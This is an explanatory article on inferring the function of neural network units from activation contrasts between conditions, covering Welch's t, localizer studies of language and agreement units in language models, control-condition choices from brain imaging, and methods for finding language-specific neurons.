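# Inferring what neural network components do from differences in their activation between conditions

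## What a contrast between two conditions measures

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of numerical settings. These settings come from training rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to find out by experiment what a particular part of the network does. A common experiment compares two conditions. Researchers run the network on inputs that require some task, and then on similar control inputs that require less of the task or none of it. They then pick out the parts whose average activity differs most between the two conditions. This difference is called a *contrast*.

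The method comes from brain imaging. Several research groups have since applied it to large language models, the networks behind chatbots, to look for parts that deal with grammar, mathematics or other people's beliefs. It takes little computation, because it needs only recordings and no extra training, and a single pass over the inputs gives every part of the network a score. But the scores are easy to misread. Getting from "this part is more active during arithmetic" to "this part does arithmetic" requires several intermediate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

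### Components, activations and layer outputs

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the *residual stream*, and its value after a given layer is that layer's *output*.

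Much of the computation inside a layer happens in its neurons. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) defines a neuron as a hidden dimension inside the layer's MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the block that processes each token's vector separately. For each token, a neuron computes a single number, its *activation*, and adds that number times a fixed vector to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). So an activation of 3 moves the stream three times as far as an activation of 1, and an activation of −3 moves it as far as 3 does, but in the opposite direction.

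Older networks often used neurons whose output could not fall below zero, so "more active" could only mean further above zero. Many current language models use gated neurons, which multiply two quantities, and the product can be strongly negative. Gerstner and Schütze examined one such neuron in the open model OLMo-7B. In 67.7% of cases its gate was positive and the other factor negative, which made the activation negative, although its weights had led them to expect mostly positive activations. A neuron at −4 affects the residual stream more than a neuron at 0, but it ranks lower in a list sorted from high to low.

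A *component*, or unit, is any part of a network whose activation researchers can record. It is often a neuron, but it can also be one coordinate of a layer's output. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) counts units the second way, so LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, has 131,072 units. The two kinds are not quite comparable, because a neuron's activation is its own contribution, whereas a coordinate of the residual stream is a sum to which every earlier layer may have added.

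### From recordings to a ranked list

The reasoning behind the comparison is what brain researchers call cognitive subtraction. Jones, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2025), in *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, explain it with people who look at pictures of faces in one condition and of houses in the other. Both conditions engage the visual system and both end in, say, a button press, so if an area is more active for faces, the researchers have some reason to think it takes part in a process specific to faces. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, carry the same reasoning over to language models: activity common to both conditions cancels, and what remains belongs to the task. (This assumes that adding a process to a task leaves the other processes as they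 were, an assumption known as pure insertion.)

To find mathematical units, Jamaa and colleagues compared 100 additions and subtractions with numbers between 100 and 200 (the *target condition*) to 100 with numbers between 1 and 20 (the *control condition*). They recorded every coordinate of every layer's output on every problem. Each token in a problem has its own activations, so they averaged over the tokens to get one number per unit per problem. (Others use the value at the last token instead, which measures the model's state when it has seen the whole input.) For each unit, they then had 100 numbers from hard problems and 100 from easy ones.

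The plain contrast is the average of the first list minus the average of the second. On its own it is hard to judge, because some units vary a great deal from input to input and a gap of 1 could easily be luck. The usual remedy is to divide by the standard error, an estimate of how much the gap would wander if the researcher drew fresh inputs from the same source. The result is *Welch's t*:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

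Here m₁ and m₂ are the unit's average activations in the target and control conditions, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations (how widely its activations scatter around each average), and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of inputs. Welch's version of the statistic allows the scatter to differ between the conditions. A large t can come from a big gap between the averages, or from a small gap with very little scatter or very many inputs.

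The last step is to sort the units by t and keep the top k, often the top 1%. In LLaMA-3-8B that would be about 1,310 units.

Ranking units by t requires choosing whether to keep the signs of their activations. Both choices are reasonable, but they can produce quite different lists. Jamaa and colleagues keep the signs, and they treat the units with the highest t as the most involved in the task and those with the lowest t as the least involved. But the lowest t is a large negative number, which means that the unit's activation fell sharply in the task condition. A unit that responded the same way in both conditions would have a t near zero, in the middle of the list. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, instead take the absolute value of every activation before computing t, so that −4 counts as 4. Their score measures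 whether a unit's activation moves further from zero, in either direction.

### Four claims

If a component ranks near the top in a contrast, the weakest conclusion is that it **responds differently** in the two conditions, meaning that its average activation over inputs like the target ones differs from its average over inputs like the control ones. The contrast is direct evidence for this if the gap is larger than chance would produce among the many components compared.

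A component **responds selectively** if it responds more to the target condition than to all the others tested, which is a stronger claim than that it responds differently to two conditions. Showing this requires more than two conditions, since a unit that responds more to hard sums than to easy sums might respond just as strongly to long words. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected units by comparing sentences with strings of non-words, then recorded those units on arithmetic equations, computer code and random characters, and found that they responded more to language. The literature uses the term loosely. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) defines the language selectivity of a spot in the brain as its response to sentences minus its response to non-words, which measures only how differently it responds to the two. The paper can rely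 on earlier imaging work that tested many other conditions on the areas this comparison picks out, but a researcher with a new pair of conditions and a new network has no such work to rely on.

Neither claim implies that the component is necessary for the task. Jun and Yoo (2018), in *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence*, attribute this to what the experiment manipulates. In cognitive subtraction, the researcher manipulates the mental process and observes the brain area, whereas testing whether the process depends on the area requires manipulating the area and observing the process. They describe a case in which one area carries out the process and a second only reacts to the first. Subtraction finds both, but damage to the second would leave the process intact.

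Researchers can easily manipulate a component of a neural network by *ablation*, which means replacing its activation with zero, or with its average value, and seeing what the network can no longer do. Removing almost any component may do some harm, so the drop in performance should be compared with the drop from removing random components. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected the top 1% of units for each of 67 points of English grammar using half of their sentence pairs, set those units to zero, and tested the models on the other half. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they removed a random 1%.

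Another comparison is with other tasks. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) picked the neurons most important for one task and replaced their activations with their values on a version of the problem with a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. Replacing the activations with zeros or averages gave similar results. This is good evidence that the model needs these neurons, and that the need is fairly specific to one kind of task. It is not evidence for choosing neurons by contrast, though, because Han and colleagues used a different score, which estimates how much each neuron's change in activation would alter the model's answer.

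The strongest claim is that the task is the component's **function**. A computer needs its power supply to add two numbers, but adding is not the power supply's function. To establish a component's function, one would want to know what it computes, what it passes on to the rest of the network, and whether the same description holds in contexts unrelated to the task. Records of when the component is active provide only part of this information. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the text is about a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. A contrast between texts on computer security and texts on gardening might well identify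 this neuron, but it would be wrong to call it "a computer security neuron".

These claims are ordered by how much each would establish about the component's role, but a stronger claim can be true when a weaker one is false. For example, a network can need a component to perform a task even if the component's average activation is the same in both conditions.

### Five components

In an invented example, a network has five components, A to E, and its answer to the task depends only on A, B and C. A researcher doesn't know this and has only recorded each component's activation on 50 target inputs and 50 control inputs.

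| Component | Target average | Control average | Standard deviation | Contrast | Welch's t | Does the answer depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7.5 | yes |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 in target, 0 in control | 0 | 0 | yes |
| D | −4 | −2 | 0.5 | −2 | −20 | no |
| E | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 12.5 | no |

C's activation is always 2 in the control condition. In the target condition, it is 4 on half of the inputs and 0 on the other half, so its average is also 2.

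For B, the standard error is √(2²/50 + 2²/50) = √0.16 = 0.4, so the ratio of the contrast to its standard error is 3/0.4 = 7.5. For E, the standard error is √(0.2²/50 + 0.2²/50) = 0.04, so a contrast of only 0.5 gives a ratio of 12.5. D has a contrast of −2 and a standard error of 0.1, which gives a ratio of −20. A and C have a contrast of exactly zero, so their ratios are zero whatever their standard errors.

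Sorting by signed t puts E first, then B, then A and C tied at zero, and D last. A researcher who keeps the top two gets E, which the answer does not depend on, and B, which it does, and misses A and C. E ranks above B because t divides the contrast by its standard error; the plain contrast is 3 for B and 0.5 for E. If the researcher takes absolute activations first, D's averages become 4 and 2, its t becomes +20, and it moves from last place to first. (D's activations are so far below zero that taking absolute values does not change their scatter.) The top two are then D and E, and the answer depends on neither.

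Components like these exist in real models, although the numbers here are convenient ones. The mostly negative neuron in *GLUScope* has the same sign as D. *Topoformer* (2025), which studies language models built so that units form a spatial map, reports a result similar to E. Its t-tests between kinds of sentence, such as those about animate and inanimate things, found strongly significant differences, but the average activity patterns for the two kinds were highly similar.

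The choice of score also affects the result. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons specific to English and to Chinese in 17 models, using scores that estimate a neuron's importance. Some language-specific structure appeared in most of the models whichever score the analysis used, but the score affected which language the structure favoured and how cleanly.

The t values in the table are correct. B, D and E do respond differently in the two conditions, though two conditions cannot establish whether any of them responds selectively. The mistake is to infer from the list which components the network needs to produce the answer. Even ablation could mislead a researcher who removed several components at once. Removing E and B together, the top two by signed t, would spoil the answer and seem to confirm the selection, even though all of the damage would come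 from removing B.

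## Functional localizers applied to language models

Many brain researchers use a contrast between two conditions only to find a region, then take new measurements to learn how that region behaves. They call the pair of conditions a *functional localizer*. This procedure is more careful than the simplest one, which is to run a contrast once and interpret whatever differs most. AlKhamissi et al. and Kryvosheieva et al. have each applied the localizer procedure to language models, and their results are among the best evidence for the contrast method.

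### Why brain researchers use localizers

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood flow in tens of thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. To combine results from several people, researchers need to know which voxels in one brain correspond to which voxels in another, and anatomy doesn't show this reliably. Saxe, Brett and Kanwisher (2006), in *Divide and conquer*, point out that even the primary visual cortex, which lies along the same fold in everyone, ends up at different coordinates when software aligns people's brains to a standard template. Averaging over people at fixed coordinates therefore mixes a region with its neighbours. The fusiform face area, a patch of cortex that responds more to faces than to objects, looks less selective on a group map than when researchers locate it in each person separately. A localizer can find the area in each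 person with a few minutes of scanning.

Choosing the region beforehand also makes the later test more reliable. If a researcher searches for the voxel with the largest difference between two tasks and then reports that difference, any noise that helped the voxel rank first also inflates the result. Using separate data to choose the region prevents this. Testing a handful of regions instead of tens of thousands of voxels also reduces chance findings and makes small effects easier to detect.

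Saxe and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Epstein and Kanwisher that used one contrast to find a brain area and a second to test what it responded to. The first experiment found an area that responded much more strongly to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. It did not show whether the area responded to the layout of a room or to the number of things in it. In the second experiment, people saw furnished rooms, the same rooms without the furniture, and the furniture rearranged at random. The area responded as strongly to the empty rooms as to the furnished ones, so the layout seemed to be enough to produce the response.

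In 2006 the journal *NeuroImage* published a dispute about whether a separate first stage is a good idea. In *A critique of functional localisers*, Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued that a localizer is part of a larger experiment with some conditions missing. They preferred a factorial design, which includes every combination of the factors of interest (say, faces and objects, each in an easy and a hard task), so that researchers can see whether the response to faces depends on the task. Saxe and colleagues replied that the extra combinations use up scanning time, and that a factorial design without a separate localizer measures the localizing effect on the same data that selected the region. They were happy to combine a factorial design with a separate localizer. In a commentary on this defence, Friston and Henson (2006) answered that the effects of real interest are statistically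 independent of the localizing effect, and that a whole-brain analysis can gain the same statistical power by searching a smaller volume. They also raised two more serious objections about interpretation. Using a separate localizer means assuming that a region selective in one task will be selective in another, and the response of a single region can't rule out that many other regions respond in the same way. Both objections seem right, and Saxe and colleagues partly agree, since they recommend comparing several regions and checking the rest of the brain. But neither objection is a reason not to find the region on separate data first.

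The argument about scanning time mostly doesn't apply to language models. Recording takes little time and covers every unit, so researchers can run as many combinations of conditions as they like and also look at the units they did not select. Individual differences are a bigger problem, though. Two people's visual cortices are in roughly the same place, but coordinate 2,000 of layer 10 in one model has no counterpart in a model that someone else trained. A localizer can pick out comparable sets of units in both models, if both have them.

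### The language network

AlKhamissi and colleagues started from the localizer that neuroscientists use to find the brain's *language network*, a set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more to sentences than to strings of non-words. They analysed 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used ten in the experiments on language and ten in experiments on reasoning and social understanding, with two in both groups.

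The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, all of which neuroscientists had already used with people. One sentence begins "to the directors the problem appeared", and one non-word string begins "ot momp vo detlerence". Models often split a word into several tokens, so the researchers cut every input to 12 tokens to keep the lengths similar. They recorded the output of every transformer block (one layer of the model) at the last token, then computed Welch's t for each unit to compare its activations on sentences with its activations on non-words. The units with the highest positive t, usually the top 1%, became the model's "language network".

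To test whether the models needed these units, the researchers removed them and compared the damage with that from removing the same number of random units, averaged over three random draws. Given "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" both when intact and when missing a random 1% of its units. Without the top 1%, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool".

They also measured the damage on SyntaxGym and BLiMP, which test grammar, and on GLUE, which tests language understanding more broadly. This table gives the average score over the three benchmarks, in per cent, for four of the models and for all ten together.

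| Model | Intact | Without top 0.125% | Without top 1% | Without random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Average of ten models | 73.3 | 61.0 | 44.8 | 70.9 |

Removing the top 1% of units lowered the models' scores by 28.5 points on average, while removing a random 1% lowered them by 2.4. On BLiMP, where a model has to prefer the grammatical sentence of a pair and guessing gives 50%, several models fell almost to chance. The effects went in the same direction in all ten models, but the models differed a good deal in how concentrated the damage was. Gemma-2B lost 24 points without its top 46 units, more than it lost without 368 random ones, while LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct lost less than 2 points without its top 163.

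The comparison with random units shows that the selected units matter more than most, but not that they matter because of language. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) suggests that the localizer may simply have selected outlier units, whose removal would harm a model on any task. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not rule this out by testing other abilities because, as they acknowledge, a model without its language units can't understand its input and so fails at any task given in words. In people, by contrast, damage to the brain's language areas often leaves arithmetic and reasoning largely intact.

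Their evidence about selectivity is of another kind, and it follows the two-stage logic of brain research quite closely. Having fixed the units, they recorded them on new inputs from four conditions that neuroscientists use to separate vocabulary from grammar:

- sentences, which have both real words and grammatical structure;
- word lists, which are scrambled sentences and so have real words but no structure;
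- nonsense sentences such as one that begins "AFTER THE BONTER MELIVERED THE PERLEN", which have structure but invented content words;
- lists of non-words, which have neither.

In people, the language network responds most to sentences, less to word lists and nonsense sentences, and least to non-words. The selected units in the models showed a similar pattern, averaged over the ten models, and random units did not. Because none of the new sentences and non-words had played a part in the selection, the difference between them can't be an accident of the original 480 inputs. The two conditions in the middle are more informative still. If the units reacted only to familiar words, for example, a nonsense sentence should excite them hardly more than a list of non-words does. Together with the weaker responses to equations, computer code and random characters, this makes a fairly good case that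 the set as a whole prefers language. (The published averages are over all the selected units, so some individual units may well behave differently.)

AlKhamissi and colleagues also used the language units to predict recordings from the human language network. Very small sets, such as the top 0.03% of units, predicted these recordings better than random sets of the same size. Sets of 0.5% and 1% did not predict them reliably better or worse than random sets, so the resemblance to the brain is not good evidence about the larger set they removed in the ablation experiments.

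### Reasoning and other people's beliefs

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried the procedure on two other abilities that neuroscientists have localized. The *multiple demand network* is a set of brain areas that respond more to hard problems than to easy ones across many kinds of task, and its localizer contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic. The *theory of mind network* is involved in reasoning about what people think. Its localizer contrasts ten stories in which someone has a false belief with ten in which a photograph, map or text is outdated. In one of the belief stories, a family leaves a game expecting it to be postponed and so has the wrong idea of the final score. Both kinds of story involve a mismatch with reality, but only the belief stories involve a mismatch in someone's mind. For these two localizers, the researchers averaged activations over all tokens instead of using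 only the last one.

The results were much weaker. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the ten models scored 37.5% on average when intact, 34.3% without the top 1% of multiple-demand units, and 35.7% without a random 1% of units. Removing a network for demanding problems should do the most harm on the hardest questions, but AlKhamissi and colleagues saw this pattern clearly in only three models. On questions about stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away, the average was 64.9% for intact models, 60.0% without the theory-of-mind units, and 60.1% without random ones. On the false-belief questions alone, removing the theory-of-mind units did slightly more harm than removing random ones, lowering accuracy from 61.7% to 50.9% rather than 53.8%. But in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removing random units did far more harm, with accuracy on these questions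 at 46.9%, compared with 77.1% without the theory-of-mind units.

This result is hard to interpret. The models may have no such networks, or the networks may be too spread out for the top 1% of units to capture. The test may also have been too weak to find them. Ten stories per condition are few for estimating t in more than 100,000 units, and several models scored near chance before any units were removed, so their scores had little room to fall. Still, a method that works for language need not work for every function that neuroscientists have a localizer for. When Jamaa and colleagues tested these two localizers further, removing the top-ranked units did not reliably reduce performance the most.

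### Units for grammatical agreement

Sentences and strings of non-words differ in many ways. Kryvosheieva and colleagues used a much narrower contrast, between grammatical sentences and ungrammatical ones that are otherwise almost the same. They mainly used BLiMP, which has 1,000 such pairs for each of 67 points of English grammar, including agreement between a determiner and its noun ("these cats" but not "these cat"). They studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters.

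For each point of grammar, they recorded every layer's output at the last token, took the absolute value of each activation, computed Welch's t and kept the top 1% of units. They describe taking the absolute value as part of AlKhamissi and colleagues' approach, which defines the language network by differences in activation "magnitude". The ranking is still one-sided because it keeps units that move further from zero for one member of the pairs and leaves out those that do so for the other.

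Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested whether the localizer would select the same units when given different sentences. They split the 1,000 pairs in half and ran the localizer on each half. Between 63% and 95% of the selected units were the same, depending on the point of grammar, where chance would give 1%. They also repeated the procedure with only grammatical sentences, half of them labelled "ungrammatical", and the overlap dropped to 1.03%. Units with unusually large or variable activations might have topped the list whatever the labels were, but this drop indicates that they did not. BLiMP's sentences come from templates, so the two halves resemble each other more than two samples of ordinary English would, but the researchers also found significant overlap with units that they localized on other collections of sentences.

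The main finding is that points of grammar involving agreement tend to share units. English has agreement between determiners and nouns, between subjects and verbs ("the cat sleeps"), and between *anaphors*, such as "herself", and the words they refer back to. Two points of determiner-noun agreement shared 68.9% of their units on average, compared with 40.3% for subject-verb agreement and 23.1% for anaphor agreement. Different kinds of agreement also shared units with each other. Each kind had 15% to 23% of its units in common with the other kinds, but only 6% to 8% with points of grammar that don't involve agreement. Many of the other categories that linguists use showed little overlap of this kind. Two points of grammar about quantifiers, for instance, shared only 2.1% of their units. No unit in any model made the top 1% for all 67 points, so there was no sign of a general "grammar unit".

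To check whether the overlap reflects agreement, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. The units they localized with these swaps had a 13.3% overlap with the agreement units. They conclude that the agreement units mainly capture grammar, because 13.3% is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement. But it isn't much lower than 15%, and it's higher than the 6% to 8% that agreement shares with other points of grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to a changed or unexpected word rather than to agreement.

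The pattern extends to other languages, though less clearly. In Gemma-3-4B, some kinds of agreement in Russian and Chinese formed similar clusters. English agreement shared about 10% of its units with Russian agreement and about 2% with Chinese. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46). This relationship would be surprising if the localizer were picking units more or less at random.

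When Kryvosheieva and colleagues removed the top 1% of units, accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, but the loss varied widely between models. Gemma lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while the other five lost between 0.76 and 5.54. DeepSeek had the smallest loss, and its effects were inconsistent. The result also depends on the number of units removed.

| Share of units removed | Loss from selected units (points) | Loss from random units (points) |
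|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

At 0.5%, ablating the selected units does more than five times as much damage as ablating random ones. At 5%, the difference is small, presumably because removing so much of a model breaks it regardless of which units go. Kryvosheieva and colleagues also found no significant relationship between how consistent the units for a point of grammar were and how much ablation hurt performance on it. A localizer can therefore consistently find units that the model doesn't particularly need.

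### How far the evidence reaches

Both studies give good evidence that their units respond differently in the two conditions, because both tested the units on inputs they had not used for selection. The control with shuffled labels strengthens the evidence for the agreement units.

AlKhamissi and colleagues give stronger evidence of selectivity, since they recorded their units under several other conditions and found the strongest average response to sentences. The agreement study compares lists of units rather than the strength of their responses. The units it found for agreement overlap little with those for other points of grammar, which suggests some selectivity within grammar, but the word-swapping control leaves unclear whether the units prefer grammar to meaning.

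Both studies also have direct evidence that the selected units matter more to a model's performance than random ones. In the language study, the effect of removing them is large in every model, but so general that the units might be necessary for nearly everything a model does with text. In the agreement study, the effect is strong in two models and modest or doubtful in the rest. Kryvosheieva and colleagues note that they have not yet established how much the model relies on the units *shared* between kinds of agreement when it handles agreement. One could test this by removing the units for subject-verb agreement and checking whether the model also makes errors in determiner-noun agreement, as in "these cats", but still handles quantifiers correctly.

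The recordings and ablations in these two studies don't establish what any of the selected units computes or passes on to later layers. "Language network" and "agreement units" are names for sets of units that a particular contrast picks out. Saxe and colleagues defend naming brain regions, but they treat a name as "a tool, not a conclusion", which researchers may have to change once they know more.

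## The control condition: what it removes and what it leaves in

A contrast is one average minus another, so it depends on the control condition as much as on the target condition. A poor choice of control can cause two opposite errors. If the control inputs also engage a component that the task needs, the subtraction removes that component from the results. If the control inputs differ from the target inputs in some way besides the task, components that respond to that difference remain in the results. Making the two conditions more alike usually reduces the second error but increases the first.

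### Activity that cancels out

The answer in the invented network depended on component A, but A's contrast was zero because its average was 9 in both conditions. If A had averaged 1 on a different set of control inputs, with the same scatter, its contrast would be 8 and its t would be 8/0.2 = 40, far above any value in the table, even though A would have done exactly the same thing on the target inputs. A ranked list of differences therefore shows only which components had a higher average during the task than in the control condition, not which ones were working during the task.

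Brain researchers have measured how much a control condition can remove. Stoppelman, Harpaz and Ben-Shachar (2013), in *Do not throw out the baby with the bath water*, wanted a short scan to locate the speech areas of individual people. Twelve Hebrew speakers listened to excerpts from children's poems, to the same recordings played backwards, and to noise that rose and fell in loudness as the speech did. Subtracting either control removed the response of the primary auditory cortex, which handles sound in general. But the left inferior frontal gyrus, a classic language area, showed up in 11 of the 12 people when the control was noise and in 3 when it was backward speech. Across five areas, the detection rate was 93% with noise and 55% with backward speech.

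The frontal area responded to the poems whichever control the researchers subtracted. It also responded to backward speech, but that response faded sooner. Stoppelman and colleagues suggest that the brain starts to analyse the sound as speech and stops once it has classified the sound as something else. If so, backward speech is a poor control because it resembles speech so closely.

Newman, Twieg and Carpenter (2001), in *Baseline conditions and subtractive logic in neuroimaging*, had eight people tell speech sounds apart and compared this task with rest, listening for tones, and passive listening. Activation in language areas depended systematically on which of the three they subtracted. The review *Laterality index in functional MRI* describes a study of grammar in which Broca's area showed more activation when the control condition was looking at nonsense objects than when it was naming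 pictures, presumably because naming pictures uses some of the same processes as the grammar task.

### Rest as a baseline

In brain scans, a rest condition still includes mental activity, because people at rest remember things, plan and talk to themselves. *Consensus recommendations for clinical functional MRI applied to language mapping* notes that rest is still a common baseline in clinics. Stark and Squire (2001), in *When zero is not zero*, found that the medial temporal lobe, which is important for memory, was substantially more active during rest than during several simple tasks that could serve as baselines instead. Using rest as the baseline could therefore shrink the apparent effect of a memory task, remove it or reverse its sign. For example, if activity in the area is 100 during a dull task, 103 during a memory task and 105 at rest, the memory task appears to raise activity by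 3 compared with the dull task but lower it by 2 compared with rest.

The resting activity also seems to be more than noise. In *Medial temporal lobe BOLD activity at rest predicts individual differences in memory*, Wig, Grafton and colleagues scanned 50 young adults and found that memory ability differed between those whose medial temporal activity dropped more from rest to simple tasks and those whose activity dropped less.

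Raichle, MacLeod and colleagues (2001), in *A default mode of brain function*, defend a version of the resting baseline. Certain brain regions reliably become less active when people start a demanding task, almost whatever the task is. This could mean that rest is just another task, one that activates these regions. To test this, Raichle and colleagues measured the fraction of delivered oxygen that each region extracts from the blood, which can indicate activation without subtracting one condition from another. The fraction falls when a region becomes more active, because its blood flow rises more than its oxygen consumption. At rest it is nearly uniform across the brain, even though blood flow varies almost fourfold between grey and white matter. If rest activated these regions, their fraction should be unusually low. In two groups of 19 people resting with their eyes closed, none of the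 regions differed significantly from the average. Raichle and colleagues conclude that activity in these regions falls below a true baseline during tasks.

This is a good answer to the sceptic about what counts as physiological activation, but it doesn't mean that mental processes are absent at rest. A region at its usual level of activity can still be doing a lot of work. For example, one of the regions whose activity drops during tasks consumed 35% to 40% more oxygen at rest than the brain's average. Raichle and colleagues propose that the resting brain has an organized mode of function, which demanding tasks suspend.

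Without a separate baseline, even the direction of a change is ambiguous. *Autobiographical memory and default mode network function in schizophrenia* repeats Gusnard and Raichle's point that if activity is lower in one task than in another, the first task may have lowered it or the second may have raised it. Similarly, component D averaged −4 in the target condition and −2 in the control condition, so the target inputs may have lowered D or the control inputs may have raised it.

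Rest can still be an adequate control for some purposes. In *Effective localization of high-level language with language-responsive fROIs*, Henderson, Belisle and colleagues (2026) selected language areas in two ways. They called voxels "language-responsive" if they responded more to intact speech than to rest, and "language-selective" (in the looser sense, based on only two conditions) if they responded more to intact speech than to degraded, unintelligible speech. In each of 13 areas where earlier research had found language responses, they kept the top 10% of voxels by each criterion, then tested them in a separate run. Both sets responded more to intact than to degraded speech, and to the same degree. In the temporal lobe, the language-responsive voxels had larger responses overall than the language-selective ones, and some lay slightly higher up.

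These results seem to conflict with the large effect of the control in Stoppelman and colleagues' experiment, but the two selection rules differ. Stoppelman and colleagues required a significant difference, so they found no region when the control cancelled most of the response. A rule that keeps the top 10% always returns a region, however much the control cancels. Henderson and colleagues also used an atlas of known language areas, which excluded regions that respond to any sound. Researchers who keep the top 1% of units in a language model use the same kind of rule but have no atlas, so if they compare speech or text with a very undemanding baseline, they could select units that respond to nearly any input.

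### When a neuron counts as active

A language model has no resting state, because it computes activations only when it receives tokens, and even a single token affects them. It also has no measure like the oxygen fraction to show that a neuron is at its usual level. Researchers can measure a neuron's activity relative to its average on other text or relative to zero, but either baseline is a choice, and zero is not always the natural one.

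An influential method for finding neurons specific to one language counts from zero. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, ran models on Wikipedia text in seven languages, with 100 million tokens in each. They treated a neuron as active on a token if its value was above zero. (In gated neurons they used only the gate, one of the two quantities that the neuron multiplies.) For each language k, this gives a probability pₖ that the neuron is active. They divided the seven probabilities by their sum, so that the results qₖ add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

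LAPE = −Σ qₖ log qₖ

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is low if a neuron is active mostly in one or two languages. A neuron active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of the other six languages has a LAPE of 0.47 (with natural logarithms), while one equally active in all seven has the maximum, 1.95. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, provided they were active often enough in at least one language.

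Setting the neurons for one language to zero mostly damaged the model's predictions in that language. A variant that used average activations did more damage to other languages than the above-zero rule did. In LLaMA-2 (70B), the method found only 836 English neurons, compared with about 5,000 to 6,200 for each of the other languages. Tang and colleagues speculate that English needs fewer neurons of its own because it dominates the model.

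The above-zero rule may be part of the reason. For example, a neuron that is above zero on 5% of English tokens and 60% of tokens in each of the other six languages separates English from the rest very well. But because its activity is spread over six languages, its LAPE is 1.84, close to the maximum, and the method discards it.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) looks for such neurons by comparing the full range of values. Its researchers used the same seven languages, with 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in each, and recorded the gate value of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and several other models. For each neuron, they made a histogram of its values in each language and measured the area shared by each pair of histograms, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. They then split the languages into two groups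 to make the largest overlap between the groups as small as possible. If this overlap was among the lowest 1%, they kept the neuron and assigned it to the smaller group, which often contained only one language.

To test the neurons, they replaced the values with zero or with the neuron's average over the other languages, then measured the increase in the model's loss on new text. (Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next.) The results for the neurons assigned to a single language in Llama-3.1-8B include these:

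| Language | Neurons found by LAPE | Neurons found from full range | Of the latter, average below zero in that language | Added loss, set to zero | Added loss, set to average of other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 70% | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 1% | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 2% | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 0% | 0.419 | 0.605 |
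| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 4% | 0.006 | 0.009 |

Setting the English neurons to zero did almost nothing. Setting them to their average activation in other languages cut the geometric mean probability of the correct next token to less than a quarter of its former value. Across three models, 63% to 72% of the English neurons had an average activation below zero on English text, compared with at most 9% for any other language. Shifting random neurons by the same number of standard deviations tested whether any shift of this size would do as much damage. It raised the loss by an average of only 0.013 across the seven languages, compared with 1.198 for the selected neurons.

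This is strong evidence that counting only values above zero misses neurons that matter. These neurons may be better described as close to off for English and clearly on for other languages, rather than as encoding English in the negative range, as the researchers describe them. The gate function in these models never falls below about −0.28, so negative values are always small. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English neurons averaged 0.05 on English text and 0.69 on text in other languages. Replacing their values with 0.69 switches them on where they are normally off, which may disrupt English even if English only requires them to stay off. A translation experiment fits this reading. When the researchers changed these neurons to push a model out of English, it wrote in the intended language 75% of the time, compared with 15% when they changed the English neurons with positive averages.

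The table also casts some doubt on the idea that English is a special case. For Spanish neurons, the damage differs elevenfold between the two replacements, though hardly any of these neurons have negative averages on Spanish. The two replacements are nearly the same for a neuron whose average in other languages is close to zero, so the extra damage has to come from neurons whose average is not. English still has fewer neurons than French or Indonesian when the full range counts, so Tang and colleagues' explanation may be partly right.

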